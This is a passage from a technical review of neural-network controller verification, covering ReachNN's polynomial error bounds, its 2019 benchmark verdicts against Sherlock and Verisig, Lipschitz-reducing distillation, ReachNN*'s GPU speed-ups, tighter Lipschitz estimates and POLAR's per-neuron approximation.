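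Even if the error bound were calculated exactly in real numbers, the network in the proof would differ from the one the processor runs, because the processor rounds. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000. A network that adds 100,000,000 to a small input in one layer and subtracts it in the next therefore returns 0 instead of the input. Trained controllers seldom have weights or biases that large, but the order in which a processor adds terms also affects the last digits. The error interval therefore needs to be wide enough to include the difference between the exact network and the rounded one.

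## What the 2019 experiments showed

ReachNN proved the required property in 16 of the 24 test cases that Huang and colleagues ran in 2019. It was far slower than the specialised tools. Three of the eight unproved cases are marked "No", which is easy to misread as proof that the controller fails.

### Six plants with four controllers each

Each plant has four neural network controllers: one with ReLU activations, one with sigmoid, one with tanh, and one that mixes ReLU with tanh or sigmoid. Every network takes all the state variables and returns one control input. All runs used a 12-core desktop computer with no limit on memory use.

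| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Length of a step | Width of the initial set in each variable | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 of 20 neurons |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 of 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 or 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3 of 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 3 of 20 |

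Benchmark 6 is the cart with a rotating mass that Dutta and colleagues also used.

In every case, the property to verify is that the first two state variables lie inside a goal box after the stated number of control steps, starting from any state in the initial set. ReachNN outputs Yes if the set it computes for that step lies entirely inside the box. None of the 2019 cases has an unsafe set, so a Yes doesn't rule out a collision on the way to the goal.

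### The loop with a mixed controller

The mixed case of benchmark 1 is the ReLU and tanh example on which the interval method stopped at step 25. Its dynamics are dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u·x₂² − x₁. The state starts in [0.8, 0.9] × [0.5, 0.6] and must end in [0, 0.2] × [0.05, 0.3]. ReachNN completed all 35 steps in 589 seconds, using a polynomial of degree 3 in each input and an error bound of 0.015, and its final reachable set lay inside the goal box.

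The plant's equations help explain the difference. If u were zero, the plant would be an oscillator, which rotates the set of states without stretching it. Most of the excess growth must therefore come from how the method handles the control input. An error e in the control input changes x₂ by roughly 0.2 · e · x₂² over one control step. With e = 0.015 and x₂ = 0.6, the change is about 0.001, small compared with the goal box's height of 0.25. For the interval recipe, e is the full variation of the network's output over the current set, so it grows as the set grows.

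This is the only controller on which Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with the interval recipe.

### The verdicts

The number after each verdict is a control step. Yes(35) means the computed set is inside the goal box after 35 steps. Unknown(22) means no computed set up to step 22 was inside the box, and the flowpipes then blew up. The table shows 13 of the 24 cases, with times in seconds.

| Benchmark and controller | Degree in each input | Error bound | ReachNN | Time | Specialised tool | Time |
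|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ReLU | 1 | 0.0010 | Yes(35) | 3,184 | Sherlock: Yes(35) | 41 |
| 1, sigmoid | 3 | 0.0077 | Yes(35) | 779 | Verisig: Unknown(22) | – |
| 1, ReLU and tanh | 3 | 0.0151 | Yes(35) | 589 | none applies | – |
| 2, ReLU | 1 | 0.0091 | Yes(9) | 128 | Sherlock: Yes(9) | 3 |
| 2, sigmoid | 3 | 0.0200 | Yes(9) | 280 | Verisig: Unknown(7) | – |
| 2, tanh | 3 | 0.0194 | Unknown(7) | – | Verisig: Unknown(7) | – |
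| 3, tanh | 3 | 0.0073 | Yes(60) | 1,481 | Verisig: Yes(60) | 26 |
| 4, sigmoid | 2 | 0.0096 | Yes(10) | 253 | Verisig: Yes(10) | 7 |
| 5, ReLU | 1 | 0.0040 | Yes(10) | 5,487 | Sherlock: Yes(10) | 12 |
| 5, sigmoid | 2 | 0.0039 | No(10) | 8,842 | Verisig: Unknown(10) | – |
| 6, ReLU | 1 | 0.0097 | Yes(10) | 7,842 | Sherlock: Yes(10) | 33 |
| 6, sigmoid | 1 | 0.0083 | No(7) | 32,499 | Verisig: Yes(10) | 34 |
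| 6, tanh | 1 | 0.0157 | No(7) | 3,683 | Verisig: Yes(10) | 35 |

ReachNN returned Yes in 16 of the 24 cases, Unknown in 5 and No in 3. It verified all six ReLU controllers, four of the six sigmoid controllers, four of the six mixed ones and two of the six tanh ones.

Sherlock also verified all six ReLU controllers. Verisig applies to the twelve sigmoid and tanh controllers and verified six of them. ReachNN also verified six, but not the same ones. Verisig and ReachNN both succeeded on benchmarks 3 and 4, but only ReachNN verified the sigmoid controllers of benchmarks 1 and 2, and only Verisig verified the two controllers of benchmark 6. ReachNN therefore verified six controllers that neither specialised tool did, namely those two sigmoid controllers and four mixed ones.

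Although the sampled bound is flawed, later results give no sign that any of the 16 Yes verdicts was wrong. Sherlock gives the same verdicts for the six ReLU controllers. For the six sigmoid and tanh controllers, Goubault and Putot used RINO, which relies on neither Bernstein polynomials nor Flow\*, and their final ranges all lie inside the 2019 goal boxes. The evidence for the four mixed controllers is weaker because it comes from POLAR, a later tool by the same group. Huang and colleagues report that POLAR verified a mixed controller on each of those four plants, but for benchmark 4 they list ReLU and tanh where the 2019 table has ReLU and sigmoid. These results support the verdicts but not the error bounds, since a run with an invalid bound can still reach a true conclusion.

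### Why some runs failed

Huang and colleagues' results fit poorly with their explanation that the failures were mainly due to relatively large approximation errors. Five of the six benchmarks include a failure, and in four of those five a failed run had a smaller error bound than a successful run on the same plant. On benchmark 2, for example, the tanh controller failed with a bound of 0.0194, while the sigmoid and mixed controllers succeeded with 0.0200 and 0.0215. On benchmark 6, the sigmoid controller had the smallest bound of the four and failed.

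One reason may be that the table gives a single bound per run, although ReachNN computes a new one at every control step, and the paper doesn't specify which step the reported bound comes from. Another is that the same error has a larger effect in a loop whose trajectories drift apart, and the error bound doesn't measure that drift.

A plausible explanation for the poor tanh results is that tanh is steeper than sigmoid and its second derivative reaches 0.77, compared with 0.10 for sigmoid. So with similar weights, a tanh network has a larger Lipschitz constant and a worse polynomial fit. But trained networks may not have similar weights, and the paper reports neither the weights nor the Lipschitz constants for these benchmarks.

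At least one of ReachNN's Unknown results was due to a limitation of the tool, not a failure of the controller. ReachNN could not verify the tanh controller of benchmark 1, but Goubault and Putot, using a time step of 0.05, obtained a final range of [0.013, 0.135] × [0.181, 0.232], which is inside the goal box.

### Certified and observed error

Huang and colleagues sampled the gaps between the network and the polynomial on the initial box of benchmark 2. The table compares these gaps with the certified bounds from the verification runs.

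| Controller | Observed gap on the initial box | Certified bound in the run | Target for the sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 10⁻¹² | 0.0091 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | about 10⁻⁴ | 0.0200 | 0.01 |
| tanh | about 10⁻⁴ | 0.0194 | 0.01 |

For the ReLU controller, the certified bound is about nine billion times the observed gap. If both numbers refer to the initial box, practically the whole bound is the sampling term, which can fall slightly below the target because ReachNN rounds the number of cells up. A higher-degree polynomial would then not help, because there is practically no error left to remove.

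The sampling term can't account for all of the sigmoid and tanh bounds. It can't exceed its target of 0.01, so at least 0.01 of the sigmoid bound of 0.0200 must be error that ReachNN measured at its sample points. That is a hundred times the gap observed on the initial box, so the bound probably comes from a later control step, where the box was larger or the network more curved. On the initial box, a target of 0.01 and a measured error of 10⁻⁴ would give a bound of about 0.0101, still a hundred times the observed gap.

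With two inputs, reducing the sampling term from 0.01 to 10⁻⁴ would take 10,000 times as many samples. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the polynomials are promising and that the method needs a more efficient way to estimate their error.

For ReLU networks, ReachNN could use the neuron ranges it already computes for the Lipschitz constant to check whether sampling is needed. If none of the ranges contains zero, the network is linear on the box, so sampling is unnecessary and the error bound needs only a small allowance for rounding. Loose ranges would make this test miss some networks that are linear there.

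The loose bounds were good enough for Benchmark 2 because its goal box is large, spanning 0.85 in x₂. The control input drives x₂ directly (dx₂/dt = u), so an error of 0.02 in u shifts x₂ by at most 0.004 in one control step and 0.036 over nine, if the feedback neither magnifies nor damps it.

### The price in running time

Sherlock took 41 seconds on the ReLU controller of benchmark 1 and ReachNN took 3,184, or 78 times as long. Across the six ReLU controllers, this ratio ranged from 7 on benchmark 3 to 457 on benchmark 5. Verisig was 35 to 57 times as fast as ReachNN on the four controllers that both tools verified.

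Huang and colleagues blame the large number of samples behind each error bound, even though ReachNN evaluates the samples in parallel.

The longest run, for the sigmoid controller of benchmark 6, took 32,499 seconds (just over nine hours) and ended without a proof. The number of samples it used is hard to reconstruct because the 2019 table gives a sampling target of 0.001 for all four controllers of benchmark 6, while the 2020 ReachNN\* paper gives 0.01. With four inputs, this difference changes the number of samples by a factor of 10,000. The table has at least one other doubtful entry. It lists a target of 0.04 for the mixed controller of benchmark 5, but the error bound is 0.0039 and the other three controllers of that benchmark have a target of 0.004.

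### What "No" means

For the sigmoid controller of benchmark 6, ReachNN returned No(7) and Verisig returned Yes(10). For the tanh controller, ReachNN also returned No and Verisig Yes. These verdicts contradict each other if "No" means that the system misses its goal and "Yes" means that it reaches its goal.

The published definitions of No differ. The table caption in the June 2019 preprint by Huang and colleagues defines Yes and Unknown but not No. The journal version adds that No(n) means the system has not reached the goal set at step n. In the 2020 paper, Huang and colleagues associate No with a flowpipe that enters the unsafe set, and they repeat No(7) for both controllers. That meaning doesn't fit benchmark 6, which has no unsafe set in the 2019 paper. Even in benchmarks with an unsafe set, a partial overlap with the flowpipe doesn't prove that the system is safe or unsafe.

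Under the journal's definition, No(7) is true for any controller. The first two equations of benchmark 6 are dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃). They describe an oscillator that the controller affects only through the last term, which never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. Without that term, x₁ would be between 0.85 and 0.88 at step 7 (time 3.5), and the term can change it by at most 0.21. So x₁ is at least 0.64 at step 7, while the goal requires it to be at most 0.2. At step 10 (time 5), the oscillator without that term would be near x₁ = 0.21 and x₂ = −0.85, at the edge of the goal box [−0.1, 0.2] × [−0.9, −0.6], so a small effect from the controller is enough to bring it inside.

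No(7) and Yes(10) can therefore both be correct. The definition does not explain why ReachNN stopped at step 7 when the question was about step 10. The run most likely ended early. In the 2020 rerun, the two No cases took 77 and 11 seconds, while the two Yes cases on the same plant each took more than 1,100 seconds.

Later evidence supports Verisig's result. Goubault and Putot report final ranges from RINO and from Verisig 2.0, the 2021 successor of Verisig, and for both controllers these ranges lie inside the goal box. However, the two tools did not analyse quite the same loop. Sound ranges for the same loop must overlap, but for the sigmoid controller RINO puts the final x₁ between 0.083 and 0.107 and Verisig 2.0 puts it between 0.053 and 0.082. The cause is probably the control step, which Goubault and Putot list as 0.1 instead of 0.5. The result from ReachNN\*, the successor of ReachNN,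 also changed. When Huang and colleagues reran it for the POLAR paper on a machine with 128 GB of memory, it verified the sigmoid controller in 13,350 seconds and the tanh controller in 2,416. The two No(7) verdicts are best counted as failures to find a proof.

The third No, for the sigmoid controller of benchmark 5, differs because it comes at the last step, step 10. If the whole computed set lies outside the goal box at that step, then no trajectory is in the box, and No is a genuine refutation. The ranges in Goubault and Putot suggest that this is the case. RINO's range for the final x₁ is −0.461 to −0.419, and the 2019 goal box starts at −0.4. The Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\* ranges also end below −0.4, although the ReachNN\* range does so by only 0.00002. However, Goubault and Putot print the first equation of this plant with x₃³ where the 2019 paper has x₁³.

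Yet Huang and colleagues list the same case as verified by POLAR, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\*, with ReachNN\* taking 41 seconds. The 2021 paper doesn't print its goal sets but refers to earlier papers for them. Either a changed goal box or a misprint in the 2019 one would explain the reversal. A single simulated trajectory ending outside the intended box would disprove the property, but the 2019 paper doesn't mention one.

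## Lowering the Lipschitz constant and using graphics processors, 2019 and 2020

ReachNN's sampled error bound depends on the controller's Lipschitz constant L, so changing the controller to lower L can tighten the bound. Huang and colleagues tried this at the end of *ReachNN* on a cart-mounted pendulum with four state variables. They used a ReLU network with layers of 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2 neurons as the controller and asked whether the cart would be between positions 2 and 4 after 25 control steps. The network's Lipschitz bound, the product of its layers' norms, was 874.5. ReachNN's error bound grew rapidly and became too large by step 10.

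They then trained a new network, with three layers of 50 ReLU neurons, to imitate the old one. Its Lipschitz bound was 14.7. With Bernstein polynomials of the same degree, ReachNN's flowpipes were much tighter, and the new controller's simulated behaviour was comparable to the old one's. (The paper calls x₃ the cart's position, but its equations take the sine of x₃, so there it must be the pendulum's angle.)

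The training minimises the sum of two terms:

(average imitation error over sampled states) + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₛ‖,

where W₁ to Wₛ are the weight matrices and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a smaller bound. The norm ‖W‖ is the matrix's largest singular value. If a network has two layers with norms 10 and 2, lowering the 10 by 0.1 reduces the product from 20 to 19.8, while lowering the 2 by 0.1 reduces it to 19. The penalty therefore pushes hardest on the layer with the smallest norm. Within a layer, it acts only on the direction that the layer stretches most. Huang and colleagues expect the other directions to keep information from the original network.

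The penalty applies to the product of norms rather than the network's true Lipschitz constant, so a fall from 874.5 to 14.7 may partly reflect smaller norms in a network that computes nearly the same function.

### Samples grow as a power of L

ReachNN's sampling rule makes the number of cells along each side of the input box proportional to the Lipschitz constant L, so the total for m inputs is proportional to Lᵐ.

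The pendulum's initial set is 0.05 wide in each of its four variables. With a target of 0.01 for the sampling term, L = 874.5 requires 8,745 cells per side, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ in total, while L = 14.7 requires 147 per side, or 467 million. Dividing L by 59 thus divides the number of samples by about 12.5 million, compared with about 3,500 if there were two inputs. These counts assume that ReachNN's range analysis, which can lower L on a particular box, doesn't lower it for either network.

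If the number of samples is fixed, a large L makes the error bound less precise. With 100 cells per side, the sampling term is 0.87 for the original network and 0.015 for the retrained one.

In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (2019), Fan, Huang and colleagues measured how L affects three tools on the plant of benchmark 1. They trained three networks for each tool, all imitating the same optimal controller. The table gives each network's L, verdict and running time.

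| Tool and activation functions | Smallest L | Middle L | Largest L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN, ReLU and tanh | 9.3: Yes(30), 1,063 s | 100: Unknown(30), 6,668 s | 390: Unknown(5), 13 hours |
| Verisig, tanh | 11.3: Unknown(22), 11.5 s | 100: Unknown(14), 11.2 s | 400: Unknown(5), 3.0 s |
| Sherlock, ReLU | 8.3: Yes(30), 6.0 s | 50: Yes(30), 6.0 s | 93.6: Yes(30), 6.0 s |

Sherlock's results hardly changed, which makes sense because its solver finds the largest gap between the network and the polynomial without using L. But the steepest network it was tested on had an L of only 93.6, so the experiment doesn't show how Sherlock would perform at an L of 400.

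Verisig doesn't use L either, yet it failed earlier on steeper networks. A likely reason is that larger weights spread out the weighted sums, which makes the resulting differential equations harder for Flow\* to enclose. Fan and colleagues suggest instead that a larger L activates more neurons and so produces a larger hybrid system, but this is unlikely because the size of Verisig's hybrid system depends only on the numbers of layers and neurons.

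### Distillation with a target and a tolerance

The pendulum experiment needed a value for λ, and a value that will work is hard to predict. Fan and colleagues replaced λ with a target for the Lipschitz constant and a tolerance for the imitation error, which are easier to interpret. Their method doesn't need the original training data, which may be unavailable if someone else trained the controller. It samples states, computes the original network's output at each one, and trains a new network of the same shape on these outputs.

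At each training step, the method computes two gradients, one for the imitation error and one for the squared distance between L and its target. What it does next depends on whether they conflict:

- If the gradients broadly agree, the weights move in a direction halfway between them, which should improve both quantities.
- If they conflict and the imitation error is above the tolerance, the method removes the part of the imitation gradient that would affect L. The error falls while L stays roughly constant.
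- If they conflict and the error is below the tolerance, the roles swap, and L falls while the error stays roughly constant.

Suppose the network has two weights, the imitation gradient is (1, 0), and the gradient for L is (−1, 1). They conflict because their dot product is negative. Removing the conflicting part of the imitation gradient leaves (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to (−1, 1), so a small step along it changes the error but not L. The published formula divides by the length of the gradient for L instead of its squared length, so it gives this result only when that length is one. Mistakes in the training step cannot make a proof unsound, because the verifier checks the trained network.

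The method also randomly varies the tolerance between 0.5 and 1.5 times the chosen value to avoid getting stuck. During training, L and the imitation error both fluctuated, and one often rose when the other fell.

The main test was a car that drives at constant speed through a corridor, turns a corner and avoids a square obstacle. Its network takes the car's position and heading as input and outputs a turning rate between −1 and 1. Fan and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million examples from an optimal controller, and the network's Lipschitz bound was 244.3. ReachNN ran for 13 hours and returned Unknown at step 15 of 40 because the computed set overlapped an obstacle. In simulations, though, the car always reached its target safely.

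With a target Lipschitz constant of 100, distillation produced a network with L = 100.0, and the analysis lasted until step 34, when the computed set touched a wall. With a target of 0, meaning "as small as possible" in practice, distillation produced a network with L = 13.1, and ReachNN proved in 4,657 seconds that the car reaches its goal without a collision. For a box of the same size, the lower L reduces the number of samples about 6,500-fold.

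### ReachNN\* and the graphics processor

ReachNN\*, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020, combines distillation with a faster implementation of the 2019 method. The user supplies one file with the plant's equations, the goal box and the unsafe set, another with the network, and optionally a target for L. The software has four parts:

1. A Python module builds the Bernstein polynomial for the current input box.
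2. A second Python module computes L layer by layer, as in 2019, and then the sampled bound.
3. Flow\* computes the flowpipes and compares each one with the goal box and the unsafe set.
4. An optional module distils the controller into a new network, which may have a different architecture.

The largest change is in the second module, where ReachNN\* evaluates the samples on a graphics processor. Graphics processors are designed for this kind of work, because each sample requires the same arithmetic on different numbers and no sample depends on another.

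The tool returns Yes if the computed set lies inside the goal box at some time within the limit and no flowpipe touches the unsafe set. It returns No if a flowpipe enters the unsafe set, though this does not prove that the system itself can enter it. It returns Unknown if the computed set only partly overlaps the goal box. The analysis also stops if the flowpipes grow too large. After an Unknown result, the user can run the distillation module and then analyse the new network.

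Huang and colleagues report that ReachNN\* is 7 to 422 times faster than the 2019 prototype. Both ran on the same kind of 12-core desktop, but only ReachNN\* used the graphics processor. The table shows seven of the twelve cases in the paper, with times in seconds.

| Benchmark and controller | 2019 prototype | ReachNN\* | Verdict | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ReLU | 3,184 | 26 | Yes(35) | – |
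| 1, tanh | 543 | 76 | Unknown(35) | Yes(35), 70 |
| 2, tanh | 642 | 71 | Unknown(7) | Yes(7), 69 |
| 6, ReLU | 7,842 | 1,126 | Yes(10) | Yes(10), 12 |
| 6, ReLU and tanh | 10,032 | 1,410 | Yes(10) | Yes(10), 674 |
| 6, sigmoid | 32,499 | 77 | No(7) | – |
| 6, tanh | 3,683 | 11 | No(7) | – |

The two largest speed-ups, 422 and 334 times, come from the two runs on benchmark 6 that ended in No(7) without proving anything. The largest speed-up on a successful run is for the ReLU controller of benchmark 1. The paper gives it as 112 times, but the printed runtimes imply 122.

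The comparison also mixes settings, because the 2019 and 2020 papers use the same sampling target in only four of the twelve cases. Unless one of the printed targets for benchmark 6 is wrong, some of its speed-up comes from taking far fewer samples. In the four matching cases, the speed-up ranges from 7 to about 120 times.

The graphics processor also speeds up only part of the computation. Three controllers of benchmark 1 took between 543 and 779 seconds in 2019, and each took the same 76 seconds with ReachNN\*. Sampling times would probably differ between networks with different L, so Flow\* may account for most of those 76 seconds. Since the number of samples grows as a power of L, a hundredfold speed-up with four inputs makes up for only about a threefold increase in L.

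Distillation had the larger effect in the paper's main example. This example uses the plant from benchmark 1 with a controller that mixes ReLU and tanh, and adds a box, [0.3, 0.8] × [−0.1, 0.4], that the system must avoid on its way to the goal. The analysis of the original network returned Unknown after 12,718 seconds. Huang and colleagues then distilled the network with a target of 0 and a tolerance of 0.4, and ReachNN\* verified the new network in 103 seconds. The original is very unlikely to be the mixed controller from the benchmark table, which ReachNN\* verified in 76 seconds. It is probably a steeper network, but the paper doesn't give the Lipschitz constant of either one.

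Distillation took 245 seconds on average, which the reported times exclude. With that time included, the analysis of the main example is still about 36 times faster than with the original controller. For the mixed controller of benchmark 6, the total is 919 seconds instead of 1,410. For the tanh controllers of benchmarks 1 and 2, distillation saved almost no analysis time, but it changed one result from Unknown to proved.

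### The proof covers the new network

A Yes result after distillation is a proof about the new controller only. According to the code's instructions, the distillation module writes a new network file, which the user must put into the analysis module before running the verification again. Fan and colleagues state that the retrained network replaces the original in the system they verify. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) similarly describes its own method as preserving accuracy without guaranteeing that the two networks are equivalent.

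The tolerance doesn't close this gap, because it limits an error computed over sampled states, and the two networks could still differ greatly in a small region. Its meaning is also unclear, because Fan and colleagues define the error as a mean of squared differences but sum the squares in their algorithm. If the tolerance of 0.05 for the car refers to the mean, the typical difference in turning rate, which runs from −1 to 1, could be as large as 0.22.

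A verifier could extend the proof to the original network by bounding the difference between the original and distilled networks on every input box and widening the error interval by that amount. But a bound that holds between sample points requires the original's Lipschitz constant, which distillation was meant to avoid. For the pendulum, the allowance for error between sample points would be (874.5 + 14.7) times half a cell's diagonal, about half the 2019 sampling term for the original network. The number of samples would fall only about 15-fold instead of 12.5 million-fold. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) also uses verification-aware distillation and then tries to extend the result to the original controller.

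If the original network has not been deployed, it can be replaced, provided the new one controls the system well enough. A smaller L does restrict the controller, because it limits how strongly the control input can respond to a change in the state. In the toy loop, κ(x) = −x halves the state at every step, but the best controller with L = 0.5 is κ(x) = −0.5x, which reduces the state by only a quarter per step. A state that starts at 1 is then 0.32 after four steps instead of 0.06.

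A controller cannot stabilize an unstable plant if its Lipschitz constant is too low. For example, with dx/dt = x + u and a control step of 0.5, the gap between two trajectories that receive the same control input grows by a factor of 1.65 per step. A controller with Lipschitz constant L can lower this factor by at most 0.65L, so nearby trajectories always move apart if L is below 1.

The drawback was milder for the car. With the L = 13.1 network, it turned more slowly than with the others and passed closer to the square obstacle. Verification still proved that it never hits the obstacle, but a real car would have less margin for conditions the model leaves out, such as a slippery road.

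Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, measured control performance in more detail. They combined several existing controllers into one and distilled it into two neural networks. The first learned only to imitate the combined controller. The second was also trained with a penalty on its squared weights and partly on deliberately perturbed states, both of which tend to lower L. In the table, the safe rate is the share of 500 simulated starting states from which the system stayed safe, and effort is the average total size of the control inputs over a run.

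| Plant | L, plain | L, robust | Safe rate, plain | Safe rate, robust | Effort, plain | Effort, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, 2 states | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| 3 states | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99% | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Cart and pole, 4 states | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99% | 98.6% | 29 | 27.7 |

Lowering L hardly worsened performance here. The only loss was two of 500 simulated runs on the cart and pole, and the robust networks needed less control effort on all three plants. Wang and colleagues also approximated the networks with Bernstein polynomials and computed a set of states that the oscillator never leaves. This took about 32 minutes for the robust network and 11 hours for the plain one. For the plant with three states, the analysis crashed after 12 steps with the plain network but finished within minutes with the robust one.

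### Tighter estimates without retraining

The alternative is to keep the original network and compute a smaller valid Lipschitz constant L for it. The proof then covers the controller that its designers trained, and control performance doesn't change.

The standard method is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses the limits of 0 and 1 on the activation functions' slopes, which the product of norms ignores. The ramp max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), whose product of norms is 2, shows how. If the input changes by d, let a and b be the resulting changes in the two neurons' outputs. Both lie between 0 and d, so neither a(d − a) nor b(d − b) can be negative. Expanding the brackets confirms that

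d² − (a − b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(d − b) + (a + b − d)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change a − b is never larger in size than d, and L = 1 is valid. LipSDP searches for the multipliers, here 2 and 2, that prove the smallest possible L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron because researchers have found counterexamples to a version of LipSDP with more general multipliers.

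LipSDP's matrix grows with the depth of the network, so much of the later work splits the problem into one small problem per layer. One such method, ECLipsE, has bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's and memory use that doesn't grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). Depth is a minor concern for ReachNN's benchmarks, because a controller with two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons gives a matrix with only 42 rows.

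A more serious limitation for ReachNN is that LipSDP's constant must hold for every possible input, while ReachNN needs one that holds only on the current input box. The toy controller's true constant is 1, but LipSDP cannot return less than 2 because its constraints allow both neurons to be on at once.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) also uses the region. For each layer, it evaluates the network at the region's centre and bounds how far each neuron's weighted sum can move from its value there. The resulting range gives a slope interval for the neuron, which replaces the interval from 0 to 1. On [0.8, 1.0], one neuron of the toy controller is always off and the other is always on, so the method gives L = 1, while ReachNN's own algorithm gives 1.41.

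Like ReachNN's algorithm, the method passes through the network once, but it carries a matrix from layer to layer instead of a single number. The matrix records the directions in which the earlier layers stretch the input, which the product of norms loses. Xu and Sivaranjani report bounds much tighter than those of global methods. On very small regions, the bounds approach the network's actual slope at the centre. Semidefinite solvers can return answers that slightly violate the constraints, so the software checks each answer and uses an explicit formula if the check fails. The method's regions are balls, so ReachNN would have to enclose each input box in a ball, which would be much larger than the box if the box is long and thin.

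Exact computation of the Lipschitz constant may also be possible for small networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists methods based on mixed integer programming and on branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a problem into smaller ones. All of them take exponential time in the worst case, and ReachNN would have to run one at every control step.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem for systems subject to random noise. The method checks a condition at grid points and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the points between them. To get smaller constants, it weights the neurons in each layer differently when measuring distance. It refines the grid only where a finer grid could turn a failed check into a success, whereas ReachNN uses equal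 cells throughout the box.

Badings and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs. A Bernstein polynomial keeps the network's Lipschitz constant under that measure, so a constant of this kind would also repair the proof of ReachNN's sampled bound, with a sampling term of L times the sum of the cell's side lengths. With the usual straight-line distance, a tool that adopts a tighter L also needs the corrected sampling term, because an overestimated L no longer hides the flaw in the 2019 formula. The correction is small compared with the gain from a lower L.

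One can also fix L before training. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build controllers from layers that cannot increase distances between inputs, for example by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, and then scale the whole network to a chosen constant. The constant holds by construction, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such networks can represent fewer functions, and suggest allowing controllers a larger constant if the limit proves too strict. For networks with smooth activation functions, they also derive bounds on the second derivatives, which ReachNN lacked in 2019.

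## More controller inputs, and one polynomial per neuron, 2021 to 2026

Retraining a controller can lower its Lipschitz constant L but doesn't change its number of inputs, and ReachNN's sample count grows exponentially with that number. From 2021 on, Huang and colleagues fitted one polynomial to each neuron instead of one to the whole controller.

### Each input multiplies the samples by hundreds

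ReachNN's sampling rule divides a side of length w into L · w · √m / δ̄ cells. The table shows the result for different numbers of inputs m, with L = 10, w = 0.2 and a target δ̄ of 0.01. The last column assumes a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a processor that does a trillion multiplications per second.

| Inputs | Cells per side | Samples per control step | Time per control step |
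|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 283 | 80,089 | 0.04 milliseconds |
| 3 | 347 | 41.8 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 | 400 | 25.6 billion | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 448 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2.6 hours |
| 6 | 490 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 86 days |

A third input raises the number of samples from 80,089 to 41.8 million, which is 522 times as many. The increase is more than the 347 cells along the new side because the factor √m also makes the cells smaller along the other sides. The largest speed-up of ReachNN\* over the 2019 prototype was 422 times, slightly too small to offset a third input. The polynomial grows much more slowly, because at degree 3 each added input multiplies the number of coefficients by four.

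The size of the network matters much less than the number of inputs. With three inputs, one sample takes 480 multiplications in a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 20,400 in one with three hidden layers of 100. The larger network therefore needs about 42 times the work, whereas going from two inputs to three multiplies the work by 522. Width and depth have a larger effect through the Lipschitz constant L. An extra layer with norm 2 doubles the product of norms, which with four inputs requires 16 times as many samples, although distillation can often undo this increase.

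Huang and colleagues' 2021 running times for ReachNN\* fit this pattern. On benchmark 4, which has three inputs and 40 hidden neurons, the tool took between 9 and 22 seconds. On benchmark 5, with three inputs and 300 hidden neurons, it took 41 and 117 seconds on the two controllers it could handle. Benchmark 6 has four inputs and only 60 hidden neurons, but the runs took between 1,130 and 13,350 seconds and needed more than 16 GB of memory. The comparison is rough because the plants and the values of L also differ.

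### A polynomial for each activation function

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums and then applies an activation function to each sum. Taylor models can be added and multiplied by constants without any approximation, so only the activation function needs a polynomial fit. It takes a single number as input, however many inputs the controller has. POLAR uses this fact and works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron it does the following:

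1. It computes a Taylor model of the neuron's weighted sum from the Taylor models of the previous layer.
2. It encloses the weighted sum in an interval [a, b].
3. It fits a polynomial p to the activation function σ on [a, b] and bounds the error.
4. It substitutes the Taylor model of the weighted sum into p and adds the error interval.

The last layer produces a Taylor model of the control input, which goes to Flow\* as in ReachNN.

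The error bound is the 2019 sampled bound for one variable. POLAR cuts [a, b] into N equal segments with midpoints c₁, …, c_N and computes

ε = (largest value of |p(cₛ) − σ(cₛ)| over all s) + L · (b − a)/N,

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the activation function on [a, b].

For a tanh neuron whose weighted sum has a range of width 2, a sampling term of 0.01 requires 200 samples. A controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has 192 neurons, so it needs 38,400 samples per control step, and each sample is one evaluation of tanh. The count is the same for two controller inputs as for twelve if the ranges are equally wide. Halving the sampling term doubles the count, whereas with four inputs it would multiply ReachNN's count by 16. POLAR also does not need the product of layer norms, because the steepest slope of a tanh or sigmoid is known exactly.

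Working with one variable also closes the gap in the 2019 proof, because the 1987 theorem then applies. Huang and colleagues prove the new bound correctly in the appendix, using only the one-variable fact. They also justify it as a special case of the 2019 theorem for several inputs, but that theorem is false.

### An exact bound for ReLU

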